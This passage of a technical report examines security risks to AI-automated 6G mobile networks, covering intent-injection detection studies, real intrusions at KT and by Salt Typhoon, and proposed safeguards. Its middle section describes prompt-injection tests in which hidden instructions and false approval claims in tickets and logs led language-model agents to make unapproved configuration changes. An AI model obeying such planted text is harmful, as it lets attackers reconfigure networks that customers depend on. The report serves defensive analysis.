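In September 2026, researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs published a study of *intent injection*, in which an attacker hides malicious intents among legitimate ones. *Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) describes the method and results. The attacker uses a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software, to submit intents that look like routine updates.

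The researchers created 1,100 intents, partly with a language model's help. They wrote 20 basic attacks, covering threats such as phishing and data theft, and nine variants of each. One basic attack was an instruction to drop certain traffic and keep a log. One of its variants was an instruction to send the traffic along a route that leads nowhere and limit the logging. To represent ambiguous cases, the researchers relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious.

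To check that the task wasn't too easy, the researchers built a simple classifier that looked for 88 telltale terms. It caught only about 10% of the malicious intents, though 96% of the intents it flagged were labeled malicious.

The main idea was that the timing of malicious requests might help detect them when their wording doesn't. The researchers arranged the data in four ways, with malicious intents arriving at a fixed average rate, at random, at an increasing rate, or at a decreasing rate. Their two detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests and flagged suspicious runs for a person to review.

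| Detector | What it learned from | What it caught across the four patterns |
|---|---|---|
| First sequence detector | Requests labelled safe or malicious | Between three quarters and 96% of runs containing a malicious request |
| Second sequence detector | Normal activity only | The most of any method in three patterns, but only about two thirds of runs at a fixed pace |
| Earlier detector | One request at a time | Roughly half to 60% of malicious cases |

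The labels may explain much of the earlier detector's poor result. The basic attacks and their variants total 200 malicious intents, leaving 900 benign ones. After the relabelling, 250 intents were labelled malicious, including 90 that had been written as benign. If those 90 read like other benign intents, a detector that interpreted every request correctly would find only 160 of the 250, or 64%. The earlier detector's rate was not far below that.

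Malicious requests were also far more common than they would be in a real network. If all 1,100 intents were in the sequence and the malicious ones were scattered evenly, the chance that a run of six contained at least one would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{1100}\right)^6 \approx 0.79$$

In these tests, a detector that flagged every run would catch every attack and be right almost four times out of five. If only one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 0.6% of runs would contain one, and almost all of the same detector's alarms would be false. Markovic gives no false-alarm rates for the sequence detectors, so it is hard to judge how much work they would create for the operator's staff.

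An attacker can also avoid creating a pattern, because one harmful intent may be enough. An attacker who knew about the second detector could send intents at a fixed pace, where that detector performed worst.

The study measured only detection. It lists denial of service, traffic redirection, backdoors and unauthorised privileges as possible consequences, but it did not test whether any injected intent would harm a network. An operator's other checks might have rejected many of the injected intents.

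In 2024, De Trizio and colleagues tested a detector that judges single requests. It caught 94% of malicious requests to a simulated company network. They wrote 196 malicious examples for training, based on a list of known threats, and evaluated the system on 755 requests. The gap between 94% and 60% is probably due to the data at least as much as the detectors, since the later study deliberately included misleading labels.

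### Instructions hidden in tickets and logs

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), the best experiment on network agents, tests attacks that don't require a stolen key. It gave language models ordinary maintenance tasks, such as investigating lost data packets, each with a ticket, alert, log or chat message that an attacker could have written or altered. The model then chose one of six tools. Four read information, one opened an incident ticket, and the most dangerous changed the network's configuration.

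Half of the 80 attack scenarios used blunt instructions, such as to ignore the rules and apply a change immediately. The other half used false claims of authority, such as a manager's approval or an urgent notice from a supplier. Shayoni and colleagues tested three models on all 80 scenarios. Unsafe choices included changing the configuration without genuine approval and exposing the network's layout. The tests also included ten legitimate changes, to see whether a defence would block useful work.

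| Defence | Unsafe actions after blunt instructions | Unsafe actions after false authority | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| The warning, repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| A second check by the same model, without the text | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
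| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| A check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Without a defence, the models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks overall. Attacks that claimed false authority worked better than blunt commands. This is a problem for an operator with business partners, because a factory's support ticket can mention a real machine, a real fault and a plausible deadline.

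The last defence was a fixed program that allowed a configuration change only if a separate record listed an approval for that tool, device, change and time. The attacker could write "approved" in a ticket but couldn't alter the record. The defence's perfect score therefore follows almost entirely from the assumption that the record is trustworthy. It would offer little protection if the factory's own staff could enter approvals, or if the operator's staff approved requests without examining them.

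The weaker defences worked much better on some models than on others, so an operator would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its model. With only a warning, Llama 3.1 still chose an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen2.5 in 63.75%. All three models were small and dated from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 would do.

The tools were also simulated, so no configuration changed. The experiment measured the agents' decisions, which comes closer to measuring harm than testing whether a suspicious request is detected, but it didn't measure lost calls or slower connections. Each test ended after one action, which excluded attacks where a harmless first step retrieves text that corrupts a later step.

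In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) attacked a system of six cooperating agents outside telecommunications. Instructions hidden in tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts. Four defences, including signed messages between agents and a separate set of permitted tools for each agent, together reduced the success rate across all attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The dedicated agents proposed for 6G would also call other functions as tools, but those functions mostly return structured data, which may leave less room for hidden instructions.

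An earlier 6G experiment, *Adversarial Robustness in Cognitive Systems* (2025), changed a few words in users' requests without changing the meaning much. The changes shifted a language model's scores for how much security, privacy and reliability the users wanted. The experiment measured only these scores, and a user who wanted a higher score could usually request it directly.

### How an owner differs from a thief

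An attacker can get a harmful instruction to an agent from several positions, and each calls for a different defence.

| Attacker | What the operator sees | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who alters an intent on its way | A real customer's request with changed contents | A signature that covers the contents |
| A thief with a customer's key | A valid key, but requests the customer never made | Cancelling the key, or asking the customer to confirm by another route |
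| The owner of a subnetwork | A genuine request from a genuine customer | A check on what the request would do |
| The author of a ticket or log | Text that the agent reads during another task | An approval record that the author cannot alter |

*A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who alters an intent when the network's entry point doesn't check for changes. Digital signatures would largely solve that problem, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who sends valid requests with stolen credentials.

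A thief has to imitate the real customer but may not know what that customer normally asks for or when. The customer may also notice a strange request. A detector trained on normal activity suits this situation, which is roughly the one tested in the Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs study.

The factory's owner doesn't need to imitate anyone, because the record of normal activity is the owner's own activity. The owner could even use data poisoning against a detector that keeps learning, by sending slightly unusual requests for months until the detector accepted them as normal.

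On the other hand, the operator knows who the owner is and can end the contract or sue. The owner also depends on the network, so has little reason to bring it down. The owner is more likely to try to quietly take more than its share of capacity, and requests to do this would probably look much less alarming than the phishing and data theft in the constructed data.

### Harmful requests and unusual ones

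A detector that looks only for unusual requests can flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones. The factory might move all its traffic to a backup site at three in the morning, which is unusual but may be harmless. It might also request the same guaranteed video capacity as every other day, which looks ordinary but does harm if the capacity has to come from a hospital on the same cell.

De Trizio and colleagues' system classifies both malicious and unrecognised requests as "out of scope" and rejects them. This is safe for a company chatbot, but it could shut out a factory with unusual needs. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) separates four cases: legitimate requests, innocent requests outside an agent's purpose, deliberate misuse of the agent for another purpose, and outright attacks. The distinction matters mainly after a refusal. An operator can refuse any request that would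 damage another customer's service without knowing the sender's motive, but it needs some evidence of motive before it cancels a contract.

Checking a request's wording is not enough to determine its effect. Li and colleagues note that 3GPP's specification for intent-driven management already includes a feasibility check before the system fulfils a request. But a feasible request can still be harmful, and requests that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, eight sites might each ask to reserve 1.5 gigabits per second on a link that can carry 10. Each request fits on its own, but the total is 12. *NetInspector* (2026), which checks intents against network rules, proposes keeping a running ledger of the capacity already promised and checking each new request against it. The paper covers honest mistakes and excludes attackers, but the ledger would also help against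 an owner who splits one excessive request among several sites.

The language model that interprets the request is a poor choice for this check. In tests by Li and colleagues, one decision engine detected in 45 of 48 cases that none of its options was suitable, but in a different task it sent only 4 of 120 impossible routes for further review. A fixed program with an up-to-date record of capacity would be more predictable.

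Even valid requests can cause harm in large numbers. Li and colleagues found that a system could answer every request within a 10-second limit when requests were sent one at a time, but none on time when about five arrived each second, because they had to queue. An owner could therefore slow down everyone else's requests without writing a malicious one. Limiting the number of requests per owner would help, provided the operator counted all of an owner's sites together.

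Some harm becomes visible only after the network acts. A device may confirm that it has installed a setting even though the service gets worse, so the operator also has to measure the result. When the request comes from the factory, the operator needs measurements of its neighbours' connections, because the factory could falsify its own.

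## What incidents in operating networks show

No commercial 6G network exists yet, so all field evidence comes from 4G and 5G. Operators of those networks already let some models act without approval. Attackers have got their own equipment accepted as part of an operator's network, and have stayed inside for months.

### How far operators let models act

The industry association TM Forum rates autonomy from Level 0, where staff do the work by hand, to Level 5, where software does everything. At Level 4, software monitors the network, finds the cause of a problem, chooses a response and carries it out, while people still set the goal. Level 4 applies to one defined job, such as repairing faults in the radio access network, not to a whole network (Telecoms Tech News, 2026). By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators. One went to NBN Co in Australia for managing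 a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. NBN Co's system predicts the problem, makes a correction and can reverse that correction automatically.

Whole networks score much lower. Operators rated themselves at Level 1.9 on average in *Navigating autonomous networks*, a 2025 survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value, and only 6% claimed Level 4. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a more recent TM Forum figure, with 21% of respondents putting their company at Level 3 or above. All these ratings are rough. TM Forum considers its own evaluation tool too subjective, and studies disagree. One by the consultancy Accenture put 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, while about 38% of operators in the IBM survey placed themselves at those levels.

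Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian Agent, which uses Google's Gemini models, started work in Germany in November 2025. According to Geelen's company statement, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. In the United States, T-Mobile's technology chief credits the company's autonomous network with about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, Fierce Network reports.

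The German agent also uses information from outside the operator's trust domain. In another company statement, Geelen says that one component searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size. A second component compares the estimate with the capacity of nearby antennas, and a third can reallocate resources or change settings. Anyone can announce a fake event on social media without passing the authentication required even of a partly untrusted domain.

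An invented festival would probably do little damage, because the agent checks the information it collects and measures the real load on the antennas, which an invented crowd would not raise. Ahmed Hafez, who runs network strategy at Deutsche Telekom, also says in TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* that the company's agents choose from a finite list of safe actions, and that staff review the results and can stop the AI at any point.

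Learned components control service in some live networks, but mostly in narrow jobs with human oversight. The 12 live Level 4 uses that Telefónica lists are mainly capacity planning, fault repair and software changes, which are slower than an xApp's control loops. Telecoms Tech News also cites research on 50 operators, all of which still had a human reviewer involved in handling exceptions.

### The rogue femtocells on KT's network

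A *femtocell* is a small base station, about the size of a home router, that improves mobile coverage indoors. It usually connects to the operator's core network over the public internet. The South Korean operator KT owns its femtocells and has its own staff install them, but the devices are in customers' homes and businesses. From October 2024 to September 2025, attackers connected copies of these femtocells to KT's network and used the copies to steal from its subscribers.

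South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the attackers had copied authentication credentials from lost KT femtocells into their own equipment, which KT's network then accepted as genuine (PIPC, 2026). According to Asia Business Daily's *KT Femtocell Hacking*, a separate investigation led by the science ministry examined devices seized by police and found that the rogue femtocells forced phones to switch to them from legitimate base stations. The attackers then collected the phones' numbers and identifiers and matched them with names and birth dates obtained elsewhere. They started purchases in the victims' names and intercepted the confirmation codes sent by text message or automated call.

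| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Time with access to KT's internal network | 8 October 2024 to 5 September 2025 |
| Subscribers whose data leaked | 22,227 in the ministry's count, 16,647 in PIPC's |
| Subscribers who lost money | 368 |
| Fraudulent payments | 777, worth about 243 million won |
| Fine from PIPC | 53.979 billion won |

The two subscriber counts differ because PIPC removed duplicates, such as people with several lines (안, 2026, *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억*). The average victim lost about 660,000 won. The fine was more than 200 times the total stolen, partly because PIPC based it on KT's mobile revenue.

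KT's controls were so poor that the attackers didn't need an especially clever method. Its femtocell certificates were valid for ten years. KT accepted connections from other carriers' networks and from abroad, and some routes into the network bypassed the servers that managed the femtocells. *Connecting the Dots*, an unsigned technical analysis of the case, adds that KT used a single authentication key for 157,000 femtocells, so one lost device could be enough to imitate any number of others. KT argued that the attack was new and hard to predict. PIPC replied that researchers had warned about femtocells for years and that basic access control would have prevented the attack.

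Encryption between the phone and the core should have protected the text messages even inside a rogue femtocell. The ministry found that the attackers could disable this encryption, and concluded that the flaw had exposed all of KT's users to risk, not only those who lost money.

KT noticed the intrusion only when customers complained about fraudulent payments. *Connecting the Dots* describes one rogue femtocell identity that was active for 305 days in four provinces without any payment fraud, and infers that the real purpose was to collect data on a large scale. That is possible, but the attackers might also have been testing their equipment. The paper's argument that nobody would have found the femtocells without the fraud is more convincing, because KT's own monitoring had missed them for almost a year.

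The KT case is good evidence that attackers can control equipment that a mobile network trusts, and that the operator can take a very long time to notice. It is weaker evidence about subnetworks that the operator does not own. The attackers used copied credentials, and PIPC held KT responsible for the femtocells because KT owned and operated the genuine ones. Stricter authentication would have kept these attackers out, but it would not stop a dishonest factory that had valid credentials for its own subnetwork.

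PIPC's account also doesn't mention any effect on a learned component. A base station that the network accepts could in principle send false reports about itself, as the rogue cell in the O-RAN testbed did to attract other operators' users. The people who stole from KT's subscribers had no obvious reason to try this, because reading text messages was enough to take the money.

KT is probably not the only operator with weak femtocells. In *Small Cell, Big Risk*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial 4G models for five common vulnerabilities. Every model had at least two of them, and all four shared credentials between devices, much as KT's did. Yang and colleagues then searched the internet and found 86,108 devices that appeared to be femtocells, about 61% of which they identified with high confidence. Of the total, 1,598 had open management interfaces. In controlled tests,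 they used compromised femtocells to attack users' data, calls and text messages. For ethical reasons, they analysed possible attacks on the core network without trying them on a live one.

Yang and colleagues expect their findings to apply to 5G femtocells too, because 3GPP's security requirements for them are largely the same as for 4G. Operators have not yet widely deployed 5G femtocells, so there is time to fix these problems. After the researchers shared some of their results, 3GPP's security group approved a study of how to strengthen the requirements.

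### Intruders deep inside an operator's network

Other attackers have gone much further into operators' networks. The security industry calls one group that works for the Chinese government *Salt Typhoon*. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), it compromised hundreds of companies, including the US operators AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior officials. T-Mobile caught the intruders early, after months of looking for suspicious activity. Its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre and cut the compromised system's cable.

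*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes the group's methods, drawing on investigations in several countries. The intruders often modified routers to keep long-term access. According to the advisory, as quoted by Data Privacy + Security Insider, they concentrated on the large routers at the centre of operators' networks but also used *customer edge* routers, which connect a customer's site to the operator. They moved from compromised devices into other networks over trusted connections.

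An intruder who controlled a router between the factory and the operator could delay or block the reports passing through it, and could alter any that had no digital signature. An intruder who reached the servers that store training data would have a better opportunity to tamper with it, because the operator would already have accepted those records as genuine.

These are possibilities that follow from the intruders' position in the network. SC Media describes the theft of information but doesn't mention any change to a model. Salt Typhoon also suggests that an attacker could use a compromised subnetwork more simply, by moving through its trusted connection into the operator's network. An attacker who got in this way would have little need to poison a model from outside.

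The closest real parallel to a partly untrusted domain comes from a related US House of Representatives investigation. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. The carriers' owners were known and their connections were genuine, but the US government did not trust the carriers. One carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't prove that the carrier helped the intruders, because a company can carry hostile traffic without knowing it. An operator would face the same uncertainty about a factory whose connection carried an attack.

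Access to valuable data does not always lead to detectable further harm. Intruders at SK Telecom, another South Korean operator, took the authentication keys of most of its more than 23 million subscribers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Liable for Penalty Fee Waiver Due to Security Lapses*. Such keys could help an attacker clone SIM cards, but a vice minister said investigators found no evidence of damage from cloning, according to Daum News' *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach*.

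### AI as the attacker's tool

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which follows a similar report from May and covers attackers' misuse of Gemini and other companies' AI tools. This misuse does not establish that anyone has misled a model inside a mobile network.

AI-enabled attacks could increase the number of subnetworks that send false data. If a language model helps an attacker find a flaw in a factory's server, the attacker can send false data from a site that the operator has authenticated. But the attacker could also use the server to steal designs or demand a ransom, so better tools do not by themselves make data poisoning more attractive.

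Operators are frequent targets of ordinary intrusions. In a 2024 survey cited by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 55% of telecom executives said their organisation had suffered a network security breach in the previous year. It is much less clear how many of these attackers used AI. Neither PIPC's account of the KT fraud nor SC Media's account of the T-Mobile intrusion mentions AI, and copied credentials are enough to explain how the KT attackers got in.

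### Why no poisoned model appears in these cases

None of these incidents is a documented case of an operator's model being poisoned or deliberately misled. Standards work on such attacks also relies more on research than on incidents. ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) covers attacks on anomaly detection, self-repair, load balancing and support ticket sorting. Its references include two academic papers about attacks on models, but no incident report.

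The simplest explanation is that such attacks are unlikely. The attackers at KT had access for 11 months and used it for payment fraud. Salt Typhoon wanted phone records. Degrading a traffic-steering model would have earned the KT attackers nothing and might have exposed Salt Typhoon. Attackers with a strong position inside a network therefore seem to have more to gain from fraud or data theft than from attacking its models.

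However, these incidents involve criminals and spies. A company might instead want more capacity than it pays for, or more fees from other operators' users. It would not need to break in, and an operator that caught it might treat the matter as a contract dispute and never disclose it.

There have also been few models worth attacking. Most operators rate themselves well below Level 4, and the jobs they have automated tend to be narrow. Suppose that each of the 17 operators with a validated Level 4 job had a 5% chance of an attack on one of its models in a given year, and that the public would hear about one attack in five. The chance of hearing about none that year would be

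$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.2)^{17} \approx 0.84$$

A year without a public case would then be normal, even though each operator faced a considerable risk. If 100 operators each faced the same 5% risk and half of all attacks became public, the chance of no public cases would fall to about 8%, and their absence would be much more reassuring. The 5% risk and the shares of attacks that become public are only illustrative.

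It is realistic to assume that many attacks would stay hidden. Fraud victims notice missing money, but a subscriber on an overloaded cell can't tell whether a model made a bad decision or the area is busy. Operators' staff may not be able to tell either. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 61% of respondents rated data quality as very challenging for autonomous networks, the highest figure for any data problem. Where bad data are routine, staff can attribute a model's poor performance to ordinary errors rather than an attack. Generative models that imitate genuine data, as in the simulated poisoning attacks, would make false records even harder to detect.

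Operators also do not reliably disclose incidents. PIPC found that KT had known about malware on its servers since March 2024 without reporting it, and had later deleted logs from ten of them. The commission could not establish what had happened on 38 infected servers because the logs were unavailable. A third South Korean operator, LG Uplus, reinstalled or scrapped servers before PIPC could examine them. These companies are all South Korean and may not be typical, but their conduct became public only because regulators investigated. A poisoned model might not lead to an investigation, since it may not leak personal data or cost subscribers money.

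Limited control and poor detection therefore explain most of the lack of reported attacks for now. The attackers' choices at KT and in the Salt Typhoon campaign are still some evidence that poisoning is unattractive to criminals and spies. Each of the four premises of the wider argument has support from the incidents, but no single incident supports all four. Deutsche Telekom's agent has control and reads outside information, but the company reports no attack on it. KT's attackers controlled trusted equipment for months, and the harm was fraud. None of these incidents tests whether a genuine subnetwork with another owner can corrupt a model and damage other customers' service before the operator reacts, and none involves federated learning between companies.

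If operators kept better records, a future lack of reported attacks would be stronger evidence that none had occurred. According to Asia Business Daily, KT kept its system logs for only one or two months, and the ministry has told it to keep them for at least a year. An operator investigating a suspected poisoning would also need the training data and earlier versions of the model, which ordinary system logs do not contain.

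## Safeguards at the boundary between domains, and how far they have been tested

Stricter authentication would have stopped the thieves at KT, but it would not stop a company that connects its own subnetwork under its own name. To use such a company's data safely, an operator needs safeguards that deal with the content of the data or limit the damage when that content is false. Engineers have proposed many such safeguards for 6G but have tested few against an attacker who is a genuine member of the network.

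### Checking identity and software

Authentication establishes who sent the data. Ericsson expects 6G to keep 5G's mutual authentication, in which a device and the network prove their identities to each other and create the keys that protect their messages. It also expects automated certificate management, which could make it practical to replace credentials every few weeks, so that a copied one would soon stop working.

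*Attestation* establishes which software ran on a machine. For one of the car-parts factory's robots, it could work like this:

1. The operator sends the robot a random number.
2. A protected chip in the robot combines this number with fingerprints of the robot's software and signs the result.
3. The operator checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old answer. In federated learning, the same method could show that a site ran the genuine training program, which would limit a dishonest site to the weaker attack of poisoning its data. Perin and colleagues recommend a related technology, the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor where a model can run. They note that such protections use computing power and take time.

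Attestation is harder for a learned component than for ordinary software, because vendors retrain their models often. Lin's proposed framework for learned radio functions leaves the models entirely to the vendors. A device and a base station would agree only on a numbered *profile*, which describes the radio behaviour each can expect from the other. The profile's version changes when that behaviour changes, not every time a vendor retrains a model. A model with a backdoor could therefore run under the same profile and version as a clean one. To detect such a model by attestation, the operator would need an approved fingerprint for every model file from every vendor.

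### Accurate reports of a staged situation

Suppose all the factory's robots pass both checks, but the owner wants more capacity than the site needs. The owner could put metal covers over some antennas, and the robots would correctly report a weak signal. The owner could also set cameras to send meaningless video every night, which would train the demand model to predict heavy traffic at night. In both cases, the reports would carry valid signatures and come from approved software. The traffic reports would also be accurate, because the cameras did send the video.

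Charging for traffic would discourage this. Ten cameras that each send 20 megabits per second for eight hours produce 720 gigabytes a night. At an illustrative 10 cents per gigabyte, this would cost $72, which may be too little to stop a company that gains a lot from the extra capacity. The owner could also avoid the charge by keeping the traffic inside the factory, if the model relies on figures from the factory's own user plane function.

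A *provenance record* shows where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. It cannot reveal that somebody staged the situation the data describes, but if the operator later finds out, the record helps it remove the factory's data and retrain the model.

Removing the factory's influence is harder in federated learning because the operator never receives the data. It would instead have to keep every site's update from every round. For a model with a million parameters, 100 sites and 1,000 rounds, that takes about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, which is practical to store. But the operator could not just subtract the factory's updates, because the honest sites calculated their later updates from a model that the factory had already altered. It would have to go back to the last clean version and ask the honest sites to repeat the later rounds. With secure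 aggregation, the operator could not keep the individual updates at all.

### Trust scores

A trust score summarises a participant's past behaviour. Perin and colleagues, whose work is part of the EU-funded project ROBUST-6G, propose using such scores to decide how much influence each participant has on a jointly trained model. The score could reflect how reliable the participant has been, whether its updates look abnormal, and whether its model's explanations fit what others observe. For example, if the factory's model attributes an alarm to a burst of interference, a neighbouring site should probably have detected the interference too.

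Trust scores depend on the checks behind them. False data that passes these checks counts as good behaviour, so a factory that stages its measurements undetected would slowly earn a better score.

Even when every lie is detected, a patient attacker can stay in the scheme. Suppose the operator updates a score $s$ after each report:

$$s_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,s + 0.05\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 if the report passes the checks and 0 if it fails. The operator excludes any participant whose score falls below 0.8. A participant with a perfect score could send four false reports in a row before the fifth took it below the limit. If it spread its lies out and falsified every tenth report, its score would never fall below 0.87. A stricter limit would catch this but would also exclude more honest sites with faulty sensors.

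Reducing a suspicious participant's influence has limits as well. Perin and colleagues describe a scheme without a central server, in which each site combines its own trained model $z$ with its neighbours' models:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\rho)\,z + \rho A$$

Here $A$ is a robust combination of the neighbours' models and $\rho$ is their share of influence. Suppose the right value of a parameter is 0, and attackers who have got past the robust rule make $A$ equal to $D$ in every round. If local training removes a share $\eta$ of the error each time, the parameter settles at

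$$w = \frac{\rho D}{1-(1-\rho)(1-\eta)}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is 0.71$D$, so neighbours with only 20% of the influence in each round still move the model most of the way to the false value. If local training removes half the error each round, this falls to 0.33$D$. Trust weights therefore protect a site much better when it learns quickly from its own data than when it has few records.

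Perin and colleagues also describe a way to ease the conflict between privacy and robustness. Participants can encode their updates so that others can calculate how similar two updates are without reading either. This would let an operator find an abnormal update that privacy methods would otherwise hide, but the operator still could not tell whether it came from an attacker or from an honest but unusual factory.

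These ideas are proposals for the design of a 6G network. Perin and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals would be hard to achieve in realistic conditions, because participants may drop in and out and attackers may adapt.

### Independent measurements

The most direct way to detect a false report is to compare it with a measurement that the sender does not control. The two will never match exactly, so the operator has to decide how large a difference to treat as suspicious.

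Suppose a robot reports its signal strength with a typical random error (a standard deviation) of 3 dB, and the operator estimates the same quantity from nearby devices with a typical error of 4 dB. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5 \text{ dB}$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations would miss any single false report that is off by less than about 15 dB. Averaging 100 pairs of measurements reduces the standard deviation from about 5 dB to 0.5 dB, so the alarm can detect a constant false offset of 1.5 dB.

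If walls and machinery also make each honest site differ from the operator's estimate by a fixed amount, typically 4 dB, averaging more measurements doesn't remove that difference. The standard deviation stays at about 4 dB, so the alarm has to be set at 12 dB, a factor of 16 in power. An operator could learn each site's usual difference from its past reports, but a site that has lied since it joined would then appear normal. The MARRS detector for rogue cells has the same weakness.

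It is also difficult to find evidence that the factory cannot influence:

| What the factory reports | What the operator could compare it with | What the factory could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's signal strength | The strength of the robot's own transmissions at the base station | Make the robot transmit more weakly |
| Traffic sent to the operator's network | The operator's own count | Send meaningless traffic |
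| Traffic that stays inside the factory | Nothing in the operator's own equipment | Invent the figures |
| An update to the shared model | The new model's accuracy on data from other sites | Plant a backdoor that those data do not trigger |

Even so, an independent check makes lying more expensive, because anyone who reports a false number must also spend money and equipment on producing traffic to match it. The check is weakest for traffic inside the factory, and an operator could reasonably refuse to let those figures affect any decision about other customers.

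### Limits on what a model may command

An operator can also accept that some false data will get through and restrict what the model can do as a result. A fixed rule between the model and the network can impose this restriction without detecting the false data.

In the testbed attack, the rogue cell's average number of devices rose from 4.3 to 10.6. The cell never served more than seven devices in the honest run. If the controller had refused to move an eighth device there, the cell could have gained at most 2.7 devices on average instead of 6.3. The controller orders the handovers, so it could keep count without relying on the cell's reports. But the same limit could turn away devices that need to move because a neighbouring cell has failed.

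One safeguard of this kind is the approval record that stopped every unsafe action in the tests of network agents. It worked only because the attacker could not alter it. A limit on handovers would need similar protection, so it should not rely on a database that any xApp can change.

*Towards a Security Plane for 6G Ecosystems* goes further and proposes that a network should take no security action without testing it first. The operator would assemble defences from small software tools, predict attacks, and assess the effects of each response. Before excluding a factory from a shared model, for example, the operator could see how much accuracy the other sites would lose. The paper sets out a plan and describes the work as ongoing. A test would also need accurate data about the network, some of which might come from the factory being excluded. Testing would take too long for radio decisions,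 which the network must make within milliseconds.

### Returning a radio function to conventional operation

For fast radio functions, the practical alternative is to act first and revert quickly if something goes wrong. Lin describes this procedure in detail, using the example of a neural receiver. A base station normally sends pilot signals with its data. A neural receiver may need fewer of them, which leaves more room for data. If the receiver stops working well, the base station has to go back to the normal number.

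The procedure begins before the learned function has any effect:

1. The device reports which reduced-pilot profiles it supports and under what conditions, such as how fast it is moving.
2. The base station sets up both the conventional profile and a reduced-pilot one. It also sets the rules for switching between them.
3. The reduced profile may first run in an observation state, while the system checks that it suits current conditions.
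4. The base station activates the reduced profile from a stated moment. After that, a single bit selects one of the two profiles for each transmission.

While the reduced profile is active, the device reports whether it is still valid and how confident its receiver is. Lin gives confidence a testable meaning. It is an estimate, $q$, of the probability that the device will decode a block of data at the first attempt and in time. The base station sets two thresholds, $q_{\text{use}}$ and the lower $q_{\text{fb}}$:

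| Confidence report | Meaning | What the base station does |
|---|---|---|
| High | $q \ge q_{\text{use}}$ | Continues with fewer pilots |
| Medium | $q_{\text{fb}} \le q < q_{\text{use}}$ | Schedules more cautiously or checks further |
| Low | $q < q_{\text{fb}}$ | Returns to the normal number of pilots |
| Unavailable | The device has no reliable estimate | Returns to the normal number of pilots |

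A single report that is low, unavailable or says the profile is no longer valid triggers the return from the reduced profile. A set number of consecutive medium reports can also trigger it. The base station can use the reduced profile again only after a longer period that includes a set number of consecutive high reports, which prevents the network from switching back and forth.

The device can also request a return to conventional operation. If the management system withdraws a network-side model or an update to the model fails, the base station stops activating the related profile and uses the conventional one.

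A dishonest device could abuse this procedure in two ways. First, it could force conventional operation by sending false low reports. If the base station requires ten high reports in a row, one false report in every ten would keep the reduced profile off permanently. The harm would be small. If the normal profile uses two of every 14 symbols for pilots and the reduced profile uses one, the device would lose about 8% of its data capacity. Its neighbours could continue to use fewer pilots, because the profiles apply to a particular device.

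A device could also send false high reports to keep a failing receiver in use. The base station could detect this by checking how many blocks the device decoded. If the device claims at least a 90% chance of success, about 180 of 200 blocks should arrive at the first attempt, give or take about four, so a result of 150 would be strong evidence against the claim. For data sent to the device, however, the base station relies on the device's own acknowledgements. The device could falsely acknowledge lost blocks, but it would then lose its own data. Neither kind of lie brings an obvious benefit, so this procedure seems to limit the harm from a dishonest device fairly well.

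Lin also proposes that vendors' equipment pass laboratory tests before use. To pass, a device in unfamiliar radio conditions would have to report low confidence or an invalid profile within a time limit. The tests would catch badly calibrated models, but a device could pass them and send falsified reports later.

A poisoned model inside the base station is a bigger concern because it can affect every device in the cell. The base station checks the validity of its own models and can compare their predictions with results from many devices, most of them presumably honest, so it would probably detect a general loss of accuracy. With a backdoor, however, the base station could return to conventional operation only after the damage had started.

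Returning to a conventional profile also becomes harder as the two ends of a radio link depend more on each other. Lin describes a range of designs, starting with one that uses fewer pilots but keeps the signal's familiar structure. In a later design, pilots and data share the same part of the signal, and the transmitter and receiver have to train together. The most extreme design has no separate pilots, and Lin considers it a long-term research goal. Lin would keep a conventional profile available throughout, but an operator would have to make sure that it still works after years of little use.

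The procedure is untested. The simulation in Lin's article shows how a model learns to divide power between pilots and data, but doesn't measure how well the network switches back. The closest measurement is from the testbed where an xApp responded to jamming by switching to the slowest and most reliable transmission scheme, which removed much of the added delay. Falling back to a conventional setting can therefore restore much of the service, at least when the xApp correctly detects the problem.

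### Where 3GPP's security study stood in February 2026

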